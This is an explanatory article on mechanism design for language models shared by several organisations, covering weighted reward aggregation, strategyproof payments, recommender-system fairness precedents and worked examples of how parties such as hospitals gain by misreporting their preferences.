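# Mechanism design for fine-tuning and serving AI models with several stakeholders

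## The setting and the basic terms

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that designs rules for collective decisions when the people affected hold private information and may lie about it. Auctions and voting systems are examples. Since 2023, researchers have applied it to language models shared by several organisations, where the decision is what the model will say.

Suppose a children's hospital and a cancer centre in the same city share an assistant that they bought to answer patients' questions. The children's hospital wants short, plain replies that a worried parent can act on, while the cancer centre wants longer ones that discuss side effects. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives hospitals with different specialities and departments of a firm as motivating examples, because such parties agree on most things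 and a separate model for each would cost too much. The provider cannot observe the hospitals' preferences, so it has to ask. Each hospital can report how much it likes each possible reply and how many people it represents, and either report may be false.

### Reward models and the shared objective

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software draws one, appends it and repeats until it draws a marker that ends the reply. The probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn. For any fixed question, a model amounts to a probability distribution over replies, written $\pi$, and most of the theory uses only this distribution.

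Developers first train a model on a large body of general text and then fine-tune it, or adjust it, on smaller and more specific data. In one common form of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, and the developer uses their choices to fit a reward model, a function that scores each reply by how much people like it. Further training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. An and Du (2026) stress in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that this is already a kind of vote. When raters disagree, the usual way of fitting a reward model implicitly follows the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many others it beats on each ballot. In the shared setting, each party brings its own reward model, and the provider has to choose explicitly how to combine them.

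The usual choice is to look for the model that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[r_i(x)\right]\;-\;\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $r_i(x)$ is the score that party $i$ gives to reply $x$, and $w_i$ is the party's weight, for instance its number of staff. The first term is the weighted sum of the parties' average scores for the model's replies, which economists call social welfare. The second term penalizes divergence from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model before the parties influenced it. It uses the KL divergence, the average of $\log(\pi(x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(x))$ over replies drawn from $\pi$, which is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they diverge. The penalty is needed because reward models are imperfect, and training that maximizes their scores without limit can badly damage a model's general abilities.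 The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Sun and colleagues also allow other measures of distance, but KL is the usual choice.

The problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi(x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i r_i(x)}{\lambda}\right).$$

In words: start from the probability that the reference model gives a reply, multiply it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reply's weighted total score, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), a much-used paper on training from preferences, derives this for a single reward function, and since a weighted sum of reward functions is itself a reward function, the derivation carries over. Call the distribution on the right $\pi^*$. A little algebra turns the objective into a constant minus $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. A KL divergence is never negative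 and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best available model is $\pi^*$ itself. (This assumes that the model can represent any distribution at all. Real training only gets near it.)

As an invented example, suppose a question has only two possible replies, one plain and one detailed, and the reference model gives each with probability one half. The children's hospital scores the plain reply 1 and the detailed reply 0.2, the cancer centre scores them 0.4 and 1, and both hospitals have weight 1. The totals are 1.4 for the plain reply and 1.2 for the detailed one. With $\lambda = 1$, the tuned model gives the plain reply 55% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.1$, which makes the pull towards the reference model much weaker, it gives the plain reply 88% of the time.

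Now suppose the cancer centre reports a score of 0 for the plain reply instead of its true score of 0.4. The plain reply's total drops to 1.0, and at $\lambda = 0.1$ its probability falls from 88% to 12%. The centre's average true score for the reply rises from 0.47 to 0.93. This lie is easy to find, and nothing in the objective discourages it.

Sun and colleagues rule out one cruder kind of lie by requiring every party's scores to be non-negative and either to sum to 1 or to have a maximum of 1. A hospital therefore cannot gain influence by multiplying all its scores by a hundred. However, this rule also leaves a party with far more at stake per person no honest way to express that. A party can still overstate how many people it represents, which their model treats as a second thing it can misreport.

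### Fine-tuning and serving

The provider can involve the parties at two different points. One is fine-tuning, which changes the model's internal parameters. The parties report once, the provider trains once, and every party then uses the same model for every question until someone pays for another round. In the scheme of Sun and colleagues, payment is also made once. Fine-tuning suits the hospitals because neither wants to haggle over each patient's question.

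The other moment is serving, when the finished model answers a user. In *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023) leave the models' parameters unchanged and combine the outputs of several models as the text is generated. Each advertiser has its own language model and submits a bid, and the bids determine how much each model influences the choice of the next token. The outcome and the set of parties can differ with every reply. For example, an airline may bid when a user asks about Hawaii but not when the user asks about tax.

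Fine-tuning takes a lot of compute, so a payment rule that needs extra training runs to calculate each party's payment is a burden. At serving time, each decision takes little compute, but the provider has to repeat the work for every reply, within the time that a user will wait. Repetition also lets parties watch how their reports affect the output and adjust them, which a hospital that reports once cannot do. Both settings can still share the objective above. Its solution is a distribution over replies, which a provider can try to reach by training a model or by drawing candidate replies from the reference model and choosing among them with the right probabilities.

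### Mechanisms, truthfulness and money

A mechanism is a rule that turns the parties' reports into an outcome. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) describes its general form as a set of messages that each participant may send and a function from messages to outcomes. For a shared model, the messages are scores, weights or bids, and the outcome is a model or a reply, often with a bill. In fine-tuning, the training rule produces the model and the payment rule determines what each party pays.

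The standard example is an auction for advertising space, which is a much simpler setting than a language model. Three advertisers want one space on a web page, worth \$10 to the first, \$7 to the second and \$4 to the third. Each submits a sealed bid. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid what the space is worth to them, the first advertiser wins, pays \$7 and gains \$3.

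No advertiser can do better by lying. If the first advertiser makes any other bid above \$7, it gets the same space at the same price, and if it bids below \$7, it loses the space and its \$3 gain. The second advertiser could win by bidding \$11, but would then pay \$10 for something worth \$7 to it. Lying doesn't help because a bid determines whether the advertiser wins, but not what it pays. If the winner paid its own bid, the first advertiser would want to guess the others' bids and offer just over \$7.

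A mechanism with this property is strategyproof: no party can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. In symbols, with $u_i$ for party $i$'s net benefit, $r_i$ for its true preferences, $r_i'$ for any false report and $r_{-i}$ for the reports of everyone else,

$$u_i(r_i, r_{-i})\ \ge\ u_i(r_i', r_{-i})\quad\text{for every } r_i,\ r_i' \text{ and } r_{-i}.$$

In much of the literature, a mechanism that meets this condition is called "truthful" or "dominant-strategy incentive compatible". The condition is demanding because it must hold even when the other parties lie or behave foolishly. When it holds, a party doesn't need to predict what its rivals will do.

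The arithmetic of the auction relied on quasi-linear utility, the assumption that a party's benefit equals the value it places on the outcome, in money, minus what it pays. This is fairly natural for an advertiser, but a hospital would have to put a dollar figure on giving a patient a slightly better answer. The assumption also implies that paying a dollar reduces a poor clinic's benefit by exactly as much as a rich clinic's.

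The auction also satisfies individual rationality, which means that no truthful party ends up worse off than if it had stayed out. Losers pay nothing, and the winner never pays more than its own bid. With a shared model, the test depends on what a party would have if it stayed out. Sun and colleagues require that a truthful party's net benefit never fall below zero. Their scores are never negative, so this treats a party that stays out as having no model at all. In the example, the honest cancer centre gets an average score of 0.47 from the tuned model, which passes the test before any payment. The untouched reference model would have given it 0.7, so it would have done better to stay out if it could have used that model on its own for free.

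Mechanism design uses payments in large part because of a theorem about voting that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s. Suppose that voters may rank a set of options in any order, and that a rule with no element of chance picks one winner from their ballots. If at least three options can win, then either one voter always gets their way or some voter can sometimes gain by casting a false ballot. Under plurality voting, for example, a voter whose favourite has no chance does better to vote for a second choice.

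The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that choose a single winner from rankings, so it does not settle the matter for language models, where the parties report scores and the tuned model is a probability distribution. But Sun and colleagues prove a similar result for the shared objective. If the provider charges nothing, then under mild conditions any party whose scores vary and are all above zero has a false report that serves it better than the truth, whatever the others report. The cancer centre's lie, lowering the score of the reply it likes least, is one example.

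Payments are one way around the theorem. The second-price auction avoids it because every bidder values money in the same way, which excludes most of the preferences that the theorem allows voters to have. The auction's price is a special case of an externality payment, which charges each party for the loss that its report causes everyone else. A designer who does not charge has to restrict the preferences that parties may express or choose at random whose preference counts, and usually gives up some social welfare.

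### Paying raters and charging parties

In ordinary RLHF, developers already pay people to compare replies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) groups these payments with the charges of Sun and colleagues under the heading of mechanism design for feedback. The mathematics overlaps, but the two kinds of payment serve different purposes.

The developer pays raters for honest and careful judgements, often on matters with no answer key. For this, the survey points to peer prediction, a family of schemes from the mid-2000s that reward a rater according to how their report relates to those of other raters. A good scheme of this kind makes laziness and carelessness unprofitable.

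A party here has a stake in what the model says, and it pays money rather than receiving it. The cancer centre pays because its report moves the model away from what the children's hospital wanted, and it pays more for a larger move. Of the two kinds of payment, only this one puts a price on the model's behaviour, so only this one raises the question of whether that behaviour should have a price.

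The literature does not always distinguish the two. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) describes both the fine-tuning charges and an advertising auction as ways to get truthful reports from "workers", though the people reporting in the original settings are customers. Its own setting is a borderline case, because the phone users whose feedback tunes a traffic app's model may also want to skew it. A rater who wants to influence the model is also a party, and a wage for careful work does not remove that motive.

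### History and commercial use

According to Novikov, William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed the second-price auction and its generalisations between 1961 and 1973. Dütting and colleagues, most of them at Google Research, first applied mechanism design to generated text in October 2023, with their token auction. They intended it for advertising, and their demonstration blended two advertisers' copy into one text, with the bids setting the balance between them.

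In May 2024, *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* presented MOSAIC, a strategyproof auction that changed the unit of sale to whole replies. Its output approaches the exact solution given above as the provider uses more computation. Sun and colleagues applied the classical payments to fine-tuning the same year. In 2025, Kleine Buening and colleagues studied strategyproof RLHF and found that truthfulness must be traded off against the quality of the final model. At the end of that year, *LLM-Auction* built the auction into the model by fine-tuning it to give higher bidders more prominent places in its replies.

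Work in 2026 has focused more on side effects and practicality. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) lets ad-free content compete with ads for a place in the text, and its experiments used GPT-4. The crowdsourcing paper drops payments, on the grounds that settling with phone users at every query costs too much, and instead adjusts each rater's weight over time. By the summer the field had a workshop at the ACM's annual conference on economics and computation. The workshop papers listed in *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) include ones on collusion, cloned participants and fairness. By September, *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of what people prefer in chatbot advertising, could classify the existing auctions by what advertisers bid for and how the bids alter the text.

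None of these mechanisms appears to be in commercial use. The closest is the sale of advertising space below ChatGPT's replies, through what OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* calls a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the advertising models and code are separate from the system that writes answers, and OpenAI promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that ads do not change ChatGPT's replies. Mechanisms for fine-tuning are even further from commercial use. Sun and colleagues call their setting "a potential economic scenario", and they tested it by simulating two parties on Llama-2, a small open model from 2023.

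## Choosing the parties and their objectives, with recommender systems as precedent

The shared objective is built from a list of parties, with a reward model and a weight for each. Someone has to choose these before any mechanism can run, and a strategyproof rule does not correct a bad choice. If no party represents the patients, the assistant may serve them badly even when both hospitals report honestly.

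Designers of recommender systems have faced the same choices for about a decade. A recommender system is software that picks which songs, products or jobs to show each user, usually by ranking items by how much it predicts the user will like them. The items come from suppliers (mostly called providers in the literature), such as musicians and employers, who gain nothing from a platform that never shows their items. Since 2017, researchers have used the term "multistakeholder recommendation" for designs that take suppliers and other affected people into account. *Beyond Personalization* (2019) defines such a system as one whose ranking cannot be understood as a prediction of what the user will like, for example because it promotes some items to be fair to their suppliers.

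### Who counts as a party

Robin Burke's *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation* (2017) lists users, suppliers and the platform as stakeholders. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) adds parties less directly involved, such as a songwriter who earns royalties when a platform recommends someone else's recording of their song, a child who reads a book that a system recommended to a teacher, and a government agency that polices hiring discrimination and whose rules bind job sites it may never use. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) adds the people an item is about, such as the community in a news story.

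For the hospitals' assistant, a similar list would include the hospitals, the company that sells the assistant, the patients, their relatives and the health regulator. They don't all need a vote. A designer can give a group a weight in the objective, protect it with a constraint, or only measure what happens to it. Burke and colleagues recommend measuring these effects even when the algorithm never uses the measurements. A regulator's requirements fit best as constraints, because a legal duty shouldn't be traded off against a hospital's preferences about writing style.

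The platform is a party too. On its page about recommendations, which Burke and colleagues cite as a rare case of openness, Spotify acknowledges that the cost of content, or whether Spotify can make money from it, may influence what it recommends. Similarly, the company that runs a shared model chooses the weights and the strength of the pull towards the reference model, so its own interests can affect the result without any report that the other parties could inspect.

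### Measuring what a party gets

A party's reward model stands in for its benefit, so an error in the model affects every later step. Burke and colleagues recommend starting from what people value, narrowing that to a measurable goal, choosing a metric, and then asking the same people whether the metric captures what they meant. One of their examples is a musician who wants to build an audience. The metric is the number of listeners outside the artist's regular audience who were recommended a song and played it to the end, divided by the size of the regular audience. With 300 such listeners and 2,000 regulars (invented numbers), the artist scores 0.15. A star with 2 million regulars would score almost zero for the same 300 listeners. The low score doesn't harm the star, but it could mislead a platform that averaged the metric over all its artists.

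Most platforms infer users' preferences from clicks and viewing time instead of asking. This saves users the effort of reporting but can confuse what people do with what is good for them. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a short-video platform that wanted its users to sleep more. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted clips in which celebrities urged viewers to rest. In a randomised experiment, the boost raised late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% during the campaign week, and use stayed higher for weeks afterwards. The proposed explanation is that the recommender had been showing some users fewer celebrity videos than they would have watched, and it adjusted when the campaign produced data on this. If so, the recommender became more accurate about users' tastes. Whether users were better off depends on whether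 their benefit is watching what they enjoy or getting to bed, which can't be determined from viewing data.

### Asking the parties: a food-donation service

The fullest example of asking comes from Pittsburgh, where volunteer drivers for the non-profit 412 Food Rescue take surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries. Staff chose the recipients by hand, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending food to needier places might mean longer drives. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, spent a year with the people involved designing an algorithm to choose the recipients.

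The researchers recruited 23 participants from four groups: staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions that asked them to choose between two made-up recipients, described by features such as travel time, local poverty rate and weeks since the last donation. From the answers, they fitted a linear scoring function for each person, which is effectively a reward model. Fifteen participants also wrote a scoring rule by hand, and ten of them said the fitted one represented them better. When a donation comes in, every participant's model ranks all the eligible recipients. The Borda count combines the rankings, and the recipient with the most points comes first. A member of staff makes the final decision.

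People's stated priorities depended on how the researchers asked about them. One employee's hand-written rule favoured poor areas, but her answers to the paired questions put more weight on travel time, because the pairs reminded her of real deliveries. She chose the model fitted to her answers, saying that travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. A hospital might likewise express different priorities when scoring sample replies than when writing a policy document.

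The participants also set the weights. On average they gave 46% of the votes to the staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Nearly everyone, including the donors, put donors last or tied for last. Donors' involvement ends when the food leaves the building. Each group's votes were split evenly among its members, so each of the three employees had about 15 votes out of 100, and each of the six donors had fewer than two. The Pittsburgh participants accepted these very unequal weights because they based them on knowledge and responsibility. Sun and colleagues instead base a party's weight on the number of people it says it represents.

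Lee and colleagues then replayed 1,760 donations from 2018 through the algorithm and compared its choices with those of the staff. The Gini index of donations, which is 0 when every organisation receives the same number and 100 when one receives them all, fell from 68 with the staff's choices to 42 with the algorithm's, compared with 32 when recipients were chosen at random. The median poverty rate in the recipients' neighbourhoods rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, and the median trip fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5. These are good results, although a replay can't show whether volunteers would have signed up for the new trips.

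The people who ate the food had no model of their own. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them because, the researchers explain, these clients rarely knew how the food reached them and the non-profit had no contact details for them. Patients would be in a similar position if hospitals spoke for them. The design also relied on good faith, because nothing in the Borda count would have stopped a food pantry from building a model that favoured pantries of its own size.

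### Weighted sums, constraints and re-ranking

The simplest way to combine the parties' measures is a weighted sum, as in the shared objective. The weights mean little until the measures share a scale, because there is no natural way to convert a unit of profit into stars of predicted rating. A weighted sum also allows any loss to one party if the gains to others are large enough.

The alternative is to turn some of the measures into constraints. Burke and colleagues describe a simulated shop that recommends the most profitable items among those whose predicted rating for the user exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 4.9 stars, few items qualify and profit is low. At 3.0, the shop can pick very profitable items, but users reject many of them. Profit peaks at a threshold of 4.5. The shop set the threshold to maximize its own profit, even though the constraint appears to protect users,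 and a designer acting for the users would have no reason to choose the same threshold.

Either approach can work as re-ranking, in which an ordinary recommender first scores items for relevance and a second step reorders them. For example, a hypothetical lending site shows each lender two of four loans. Lenders tend to neglect loans of more than \$5,000, so the site adds a bonus of 0.5 to the scores of loans C and D, which are both above that amount. Aird, Štefancová and colleagues (2024) used a bonus of that size in their experiments in *Social Choice for Heterogeneous Fairness in Recommendation*.

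| Loan | First lender: predicted rating | With bonus | Second lender: predicted rating | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (small) | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| B (small) | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| C (large) | 4.3 | 4.8 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| D (large) | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.9 |

Without the bonus, both lenders see A and B. The bonus changes the first lender's list to C and A, and the total predicted rating of the two loans falls only from 9.0 to 8.9. The second lender still sees A and B, because C is too far behind for the bonus to lift it into the top two.

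Suppose the site instead reserves one of the two places for a large loan. The first lender sees A and C, as before. The second lender also sees A and C, and the total drops from 9.0 to 8.1. The reserved place guarantees that every lender sees a large loan, however low its predicted rating. The bonus doesn't guarantee this, but it limits how much any lender gives up, because a loan can displace another only if its predicted rating is less than 0.5 lower.

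### Floors on exposure

A floor can also apply to a supplier's total exposure across all users. Mladenov, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems*, study suppliers who leave a platform if too few users see them. In a simplified form, their problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{q,c} n_q\,\pi_{qc}\,r(q,c)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_q n_q\,\pi_{qc}\ \ge\ \nu_c \ \text{ for every supplier } c \text{ in use.}$$

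Here $n_q$ is the number of requests of type $q$, $\pi_{qc}$ is the share of them the platform sends to supplier $c$, $r(q,c)$ is the user's benefit, and $\nu_c$ is the number of requests supplier $c$ needs to stay.

Their small example has six users and three suppliers, each of whom needs two users per period to stay. Sending every user to their best match gives the suppliers three, two and one users, for a total benefit of 10.2. (The figures here use 0.1 for a small quantity that the original leaves as a symbol.) The third supplier then leaves, its only user gets nothing from the other two suppliers, and the total falls to 8.2 in every later period. If the platform instead moves one user from the first supplier to the second, and one from the second to the third, the two moved users lose 0.2 each, but all three suppliers stay and the total is 9.8 in every period. Over the first two periods,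 this adds up to 19.6, compared with 18.4 when every user gets their best match.

In a larger simulation where some topics were much more popular than others, the method kept an average of 42 suppliers in business, compared with 34 under best-match recommendation. It also raised users' average benefit, although some of the best-served users lost a little. The simulation assumes that the platform knows everyone's tastes and each supplier's threshold, and that suppliers can only stay or leave.

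Suppliers have no weight in this objective. The platform keeps them because users need them, and it can drop a supplier if meeting its floor would harm users too much. A designer who thinks suppliers have claims of their own would set a floor for every supplier, even if that left users worse off. The same choice arises when a small clinic shares a model with large hospitals. A contract could protect the clinic because its patients matter to the overall total, or because the clinic is entitled to some minimum regardless of the total, and the two reasons lead to different floors.

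Timee, a Japanese app for one-off work shifts, has since tested exposure controls live. The app shows each worker 16 job templates, and its standard system picks those the worker is most likely to mark as a favourite. Sekiya, Otani and colleagues (2026) found in *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* that this sent workers towards popular employers with few shifts to offer. One of their alternatives gives each template an exposure quota proportional to a score, which counts 50 points for every place the employer posted recently and another 125 if the place went unfilled. Workers then take turns, in random order, to receive their best match among the templates with quota left. The version Timee deployed uses thresholds to approximate this, so that it can compute each worker's list separately.

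In simulation, the share of active job-seekers who found work in each round was 57.6% under the standard system, 64.2% with equal quotas for all templates, and 70.0% with the deployed version. The live trial ran for a month in early 2026 in one prefecture, with a neighbouring one as the control. The trial produced about nine more matches a day. The share of posted places that employers filled, already around 85%, did not measurably change. Because the trial compared only two prefectures, a local event that month could look like an effect of the algorithm. The trial therefore supports the simulation but does not confirm the size of the effect.

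### Fairness agents

Floors and bonuses are awkward to use when several groups have claims of different kinds. Burke and colleagues' SCRUF-D system gives each claim its own software component, called a fairness agent, which has three functions. The first computes how close the group has come to its target in recent recommendations. The second computes how well the group's items suit the current user, based on what that user liked before. The third ranks the items, with the group's own at the top.

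When a user arrives, the system decides which agents take part. It can pick the agent furthest below its target, hold a lottery in which an agent's probability of selection rises with both its shortfall and its fit with the user, or include every agent below target, weighted by those probabilities. The system then combines the chosen agents' rankings or bonuses with the relevance scores. Agents that have recently fallen short of their targets tend to be chosen next, so the system balances the agents' objectives over many users instead of within each list.

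Aird and colleagues tested this on film ratings and on loans from a microlending site, with three agents for each. For the loans, one agent's objective was to place large loans near the top of lists, another's was to give more prominence to countries that lenders neglect, and the third's was to give neglected sectors 20% of all recommendations. Picking the worst-off agent every time met the fairness targets well but made recommendations less accurate, since it ignored what users liked. Adding bonuses to relevance scores gave the best results. On the loans, it produced a combined fairness score above 0.9 out of 1 with no noticeable loss of accuracy. Borda voting improved fairness less.

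The four-loan example shows one reason votes can do worse than bonuses. If the recommender's ranking (A, B, C, D) has a weight of 0.6 and the large-loan agent's ranking (C, D, A, B) has a weight of 0.4, the Borda totals are 2.2 for A, 1.8 for C, 1.2 for B and 0.8 for D, so both lenders see A and C. The vote cannot reflect that C suits the second lender much less than it suits the first.

The researchers acknowledge that they chose the fairness targets without consulting the groups concerned. If the groups set their own targets, they would have a reason to exaggerate. A sector that gets 10% of recommendations is halfway to a target of 20% but only a fifth of the way to a target of 50%, so it would win more of the lottery's draws by claiming to deserve 50%. Setting up the agents is also laborious. *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization*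 (2026) leaves SCRUF-D out of its experimental comparison because someone would have to design and calibrate the agents separately for each of its four datasets.

### Suppliers who respond to the rules

The designs so far treat suppliers as passive, but suppliers change what they offer in order to be shown. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers* (Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz, 2018) models this as a game between suppliers. If one supplier's item would satisfy a user with probability 0.8 and another's with probability 0.4, an ordinary recommender always shows the first. The second supplier gains nothing from improving until it passes 0.8, at which point the recommender always shows its item instead. Such jumps can leave suppliers changing their content indefinitely.

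Their alternative, the Shapley mediator, borrows a formula for dividing the gains from cooperation. Both suppliers can provide satisfaction up to 0.4, so they split that amount equally, and the better one also gets the remaining 0.4. The system therefore shows the first item with probability 0.6, the second with probability 0.2, and nothing the rest of the time. Small improvements now bring small rewards, and the suppliers' choices can settle. The Shapley mediator is provably the only economically efficient rule that meets the paper's conditions for fairness and stability. The drawback is that users sometimes see the weaker item or none at all.

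Platforms rely partly on secrecy. Burke and colleagues note that platforms may discourage suppliers from learning how a recommender works, because suppliers might misrepresent their items to gain favour, as the history of search-engine spam suggests they would. Secrecy is a poor option for a shared model, since a hospital that pays for its influence will want to know the rule. The provider can safely publish the rule if it is strategyproof.

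Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, propose a research programme that combines these lines of work. They argue that a platform should model the incentives of everyone involved and plan over long periods. It would use social choice (the theory of voting and collective decisions) to trade one group's benefit against another's, and mechanism design to deal with private information and strategic behaviour. This is close to the agenda for shared language models, though the kind of output is different.

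### From recommenders to a shared model

The arithmetic of re-ranking carries over almost exactly. Taking logarithms of the exact solution to the shared objective gives

$$\log \pi^*(x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(x) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_i w_i r_i(x) + \text{constant}.$$

The reference model gives each reply a base score, as the relevance prediction does for each loan, and the parties' scores act as bonuses. In choosing the weights, one again has to ask whether the scores share a scale and who decides how large a bonus each party gets.

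Floors are harder to transfer. A recommender can make up for one supplier's loss by slightly changing the list for a user who hardly minds. *Towards a Fair Marketplace* (Mehrotra, McInerney and colleagues, 2018), a Spotify study, did this by adjusting the policy to each listener's tolerance for fair content. It reported that policies optimising relevance and fairness together were substantially fairer to suppliers, with no noticeable decline in listeners' satisfaction.

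There is less room to adjust a shared model while guaranteeing each party a minimum score. In the earlier two-reply example, the reference model gives the children's hospital an average score of 0.6 and the cancer centre 0.7. Suppose a contract guaranteed each of them at least that score. More plain replies would lower the cancer centre's score and fewer would lower the children's hospital's, so only the unchanged reference model would satisfy the contract. With many kinds of question there would be more room, because a hospital could accept lower scores on questions it cares little about in return for higher scores on others.

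Before building any mechanism, a designer should check whether the parties need to share one behaviour. If the software can identify which hospital a patient comes from, it could add an instruction to each question so that one hospital's patients get plain replies and the other's get detailed ones. Both hospitals would then score 1 and have nothing to bargain over. This doesn't help when the parties care about the same reply, as when two advertisers want a place in one answer, or two departments share a model that answers the public on behalf of the whole firm.

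Recommenders can also infer what parties want from their actions, which a shared model may not be able to observe. Timee judges how badly employers need workers from the shifts they post, rather than by asking them. An employer that posted unnecessary shifts would soon have workers it didn't need, because the app confirms a match as soon as someone applies. A hospital that reports a score of 0 for a reply whose true score is 0.4 faces no comparable consequence.

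## How a party gains by misreporting its preferences

A designer can test whether a training rule rewards lying before any party uses it. The designer fixes every party's true scores and computes the model that results when all of them report honestly, then changes only one party's report and computes the model again. If the second model has a higher average score than the first under that party's true scores, the rule is not strategyproof. Finding no such case doesn't prove that the rule is strategyproof, because the search may have missed a lie that would help.

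### A worked example

Suppose the hospitals' assistant can give a plain, mixed or detailed reply. The children's hospital (party 1) has true scores $r_1 = (1,\ 0.6,\ 0.2)$ for these replies, in that order, and the cancer centre (party 2) has $r_2 = (0.2,\ 0.6,\ 1)$. Both parties have weight 1, the reference model gives each reply a probability of 1/3, $\lambda$ is 1, and nobody pays anything.

If both hospitals report honestly, every reply has a total score of 1.2. The exact solution then multiplies each reference probability by the same factor, so the model doesn't change and each hospital gets an average score of 0.600.

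Now the children's hospital reports $(1,\ 0.6,\ 0)$. The totals become 1.2, 1.2 and 1.0, so the factors are $e^{1.2} \approx 3.32$, $3.32$ and $e^{1.0} \approx 2.72$. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 35.5%, 35.5% and 29.0%. The hospital's expected score, using its true preferences, is $0.355 \times 1 + 0.355 \times 0.6 + 0.290 \times 0.2 \approx 0.626$. It does slightly better if it also reports 0 for the mixed reply.

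| Report by the children's hospital | Plain | Mixed | Detailed | Its true average | Cancer centre's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.6, 0.2), the truth | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| (1, 0.6, 0) | 35.5% | 35.5% | 29.0% | 0.626 | 0.574 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 42.2% | 23.2% | 34.6% | 0.631 | 0.569 |

It may seem odd that a hospital gains by disowning a reply it scores at 0.6. Write $V_1$ for its true average and $r_1'(x)$ for the score it reports for reply $x$. Differentiating the exact solution gives

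$$\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial r_1'(x)} = \frac{w_1}{\lambda}\,\pi(x)\,\bigl(r_1(x) - V_1\bigr).$$

A party therefore gains by overstating its score for any reply it likes more than its current average, and by understating its score for any reply it likes less. At the honest outcome, the mixed reply scores exactly the average, so a small change to its reported score gains nothing. Once the lie about the detailed reply has raised the average to 0.626, the mixed reply is below average, and the hospital gains by lowering its reported score too. If scores must lie between 0 and 1, a party that keeps following this rule ends up reporting only ones and zeros. The children's hospital's best report here is $(1,\ 0,\ 0)$. An honest hospital that cared only about plain replies would send the same report, so the provider cannot detect the lie from the report alone.

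The cancer centre can misreport too, by submitting $(0,\ 0,\ 1)$. The model then gives the plain and detailed replies 42% each and the mixed reply 16%, and both averages return to 0.600. Neither hospital has gained anything, but the mixed reply is half as common as before and the model has moved away from the reference model. Yet if only one hospital went back to reporting truthfully, its average would drop to 0.569.

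The gains are small because a $\lambda$ of 1 keeps the model close to the reference. At $\lambda = 0.1$, each hospital still gets 0.600 under honest reporting, but if the children's hospital reports $(1,\ 0,\ 0)$, it now gets 0.904 and the honest cancer centre gets 0.296. Lowering $\lambda$ lets the parties' preferences shape the model more strongly, but it also increases the gain from lying.

### When the truth is not the best report

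Sun and colleagues prove two theorems showing that the example is typical when the provider charges nothing. Both assume that each party reports its size truthfully and that the tuned model gives every reply a nonzero probability.

Under Theorem 4.2, a party that gives every reply the same score can't gain by lying, because it benefits equally from any model. A party whose scores vary and are all above zero can gain by reporting a lower score for its worst reply. When the rule requires a maximum score of 1, this makes the worst reply less likely and every other reply more likely, so the average of the party's true scores must rise.

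The proof needs one more step when scores must add up to 1, because the party must reassign the points it removes. It moves them to its favourite reply. The favourite then becomes more likely and the worst reply less likely, while the probabilities of the other replies either all rise or all fall. The party gains in both cases, because any probability the other replies lose goes to the favourite, and any they gain comes from the worst reply.

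A party can tell this lie without knowing anything about the others. Sun and colleagues also tried it on 100,000 random games with five groups and ten possible outputs. The average gain grew with the size of the lie and then levelled off.

Theorem 4.3 covers a party whose lowest score is already zero, so that it has no room to lower it. Such a party has to lie about replies in the middle of its range. To find out which way to lie, the theorem uses a function

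$$t(z) = \sum_x \frac{\bigl(r_i(z) - r_i(x)\bigr)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}{f''\!\left(\pi(x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\right)},$$

where $f$ defines the measure of distance from the reference model. For KL divergence, $f(u) = \lambda u \log u$ and $f''(u) = \lambda/u$, which reduces the formula to $t(z) = (r_i(z) - V_i)/\lambda$. This is the comparison from the worked example: the party's score for a reply minus its average score. When the rule requires a maximum score of 1, a single reply with a score strictly between 0 and 1 and a $t$ other than zero is enough to make the truth a losing report. When scores must add up to 1, understating a below-average reply still works, but overstating an above-average one requires a further condition on the reply that gives up the points.

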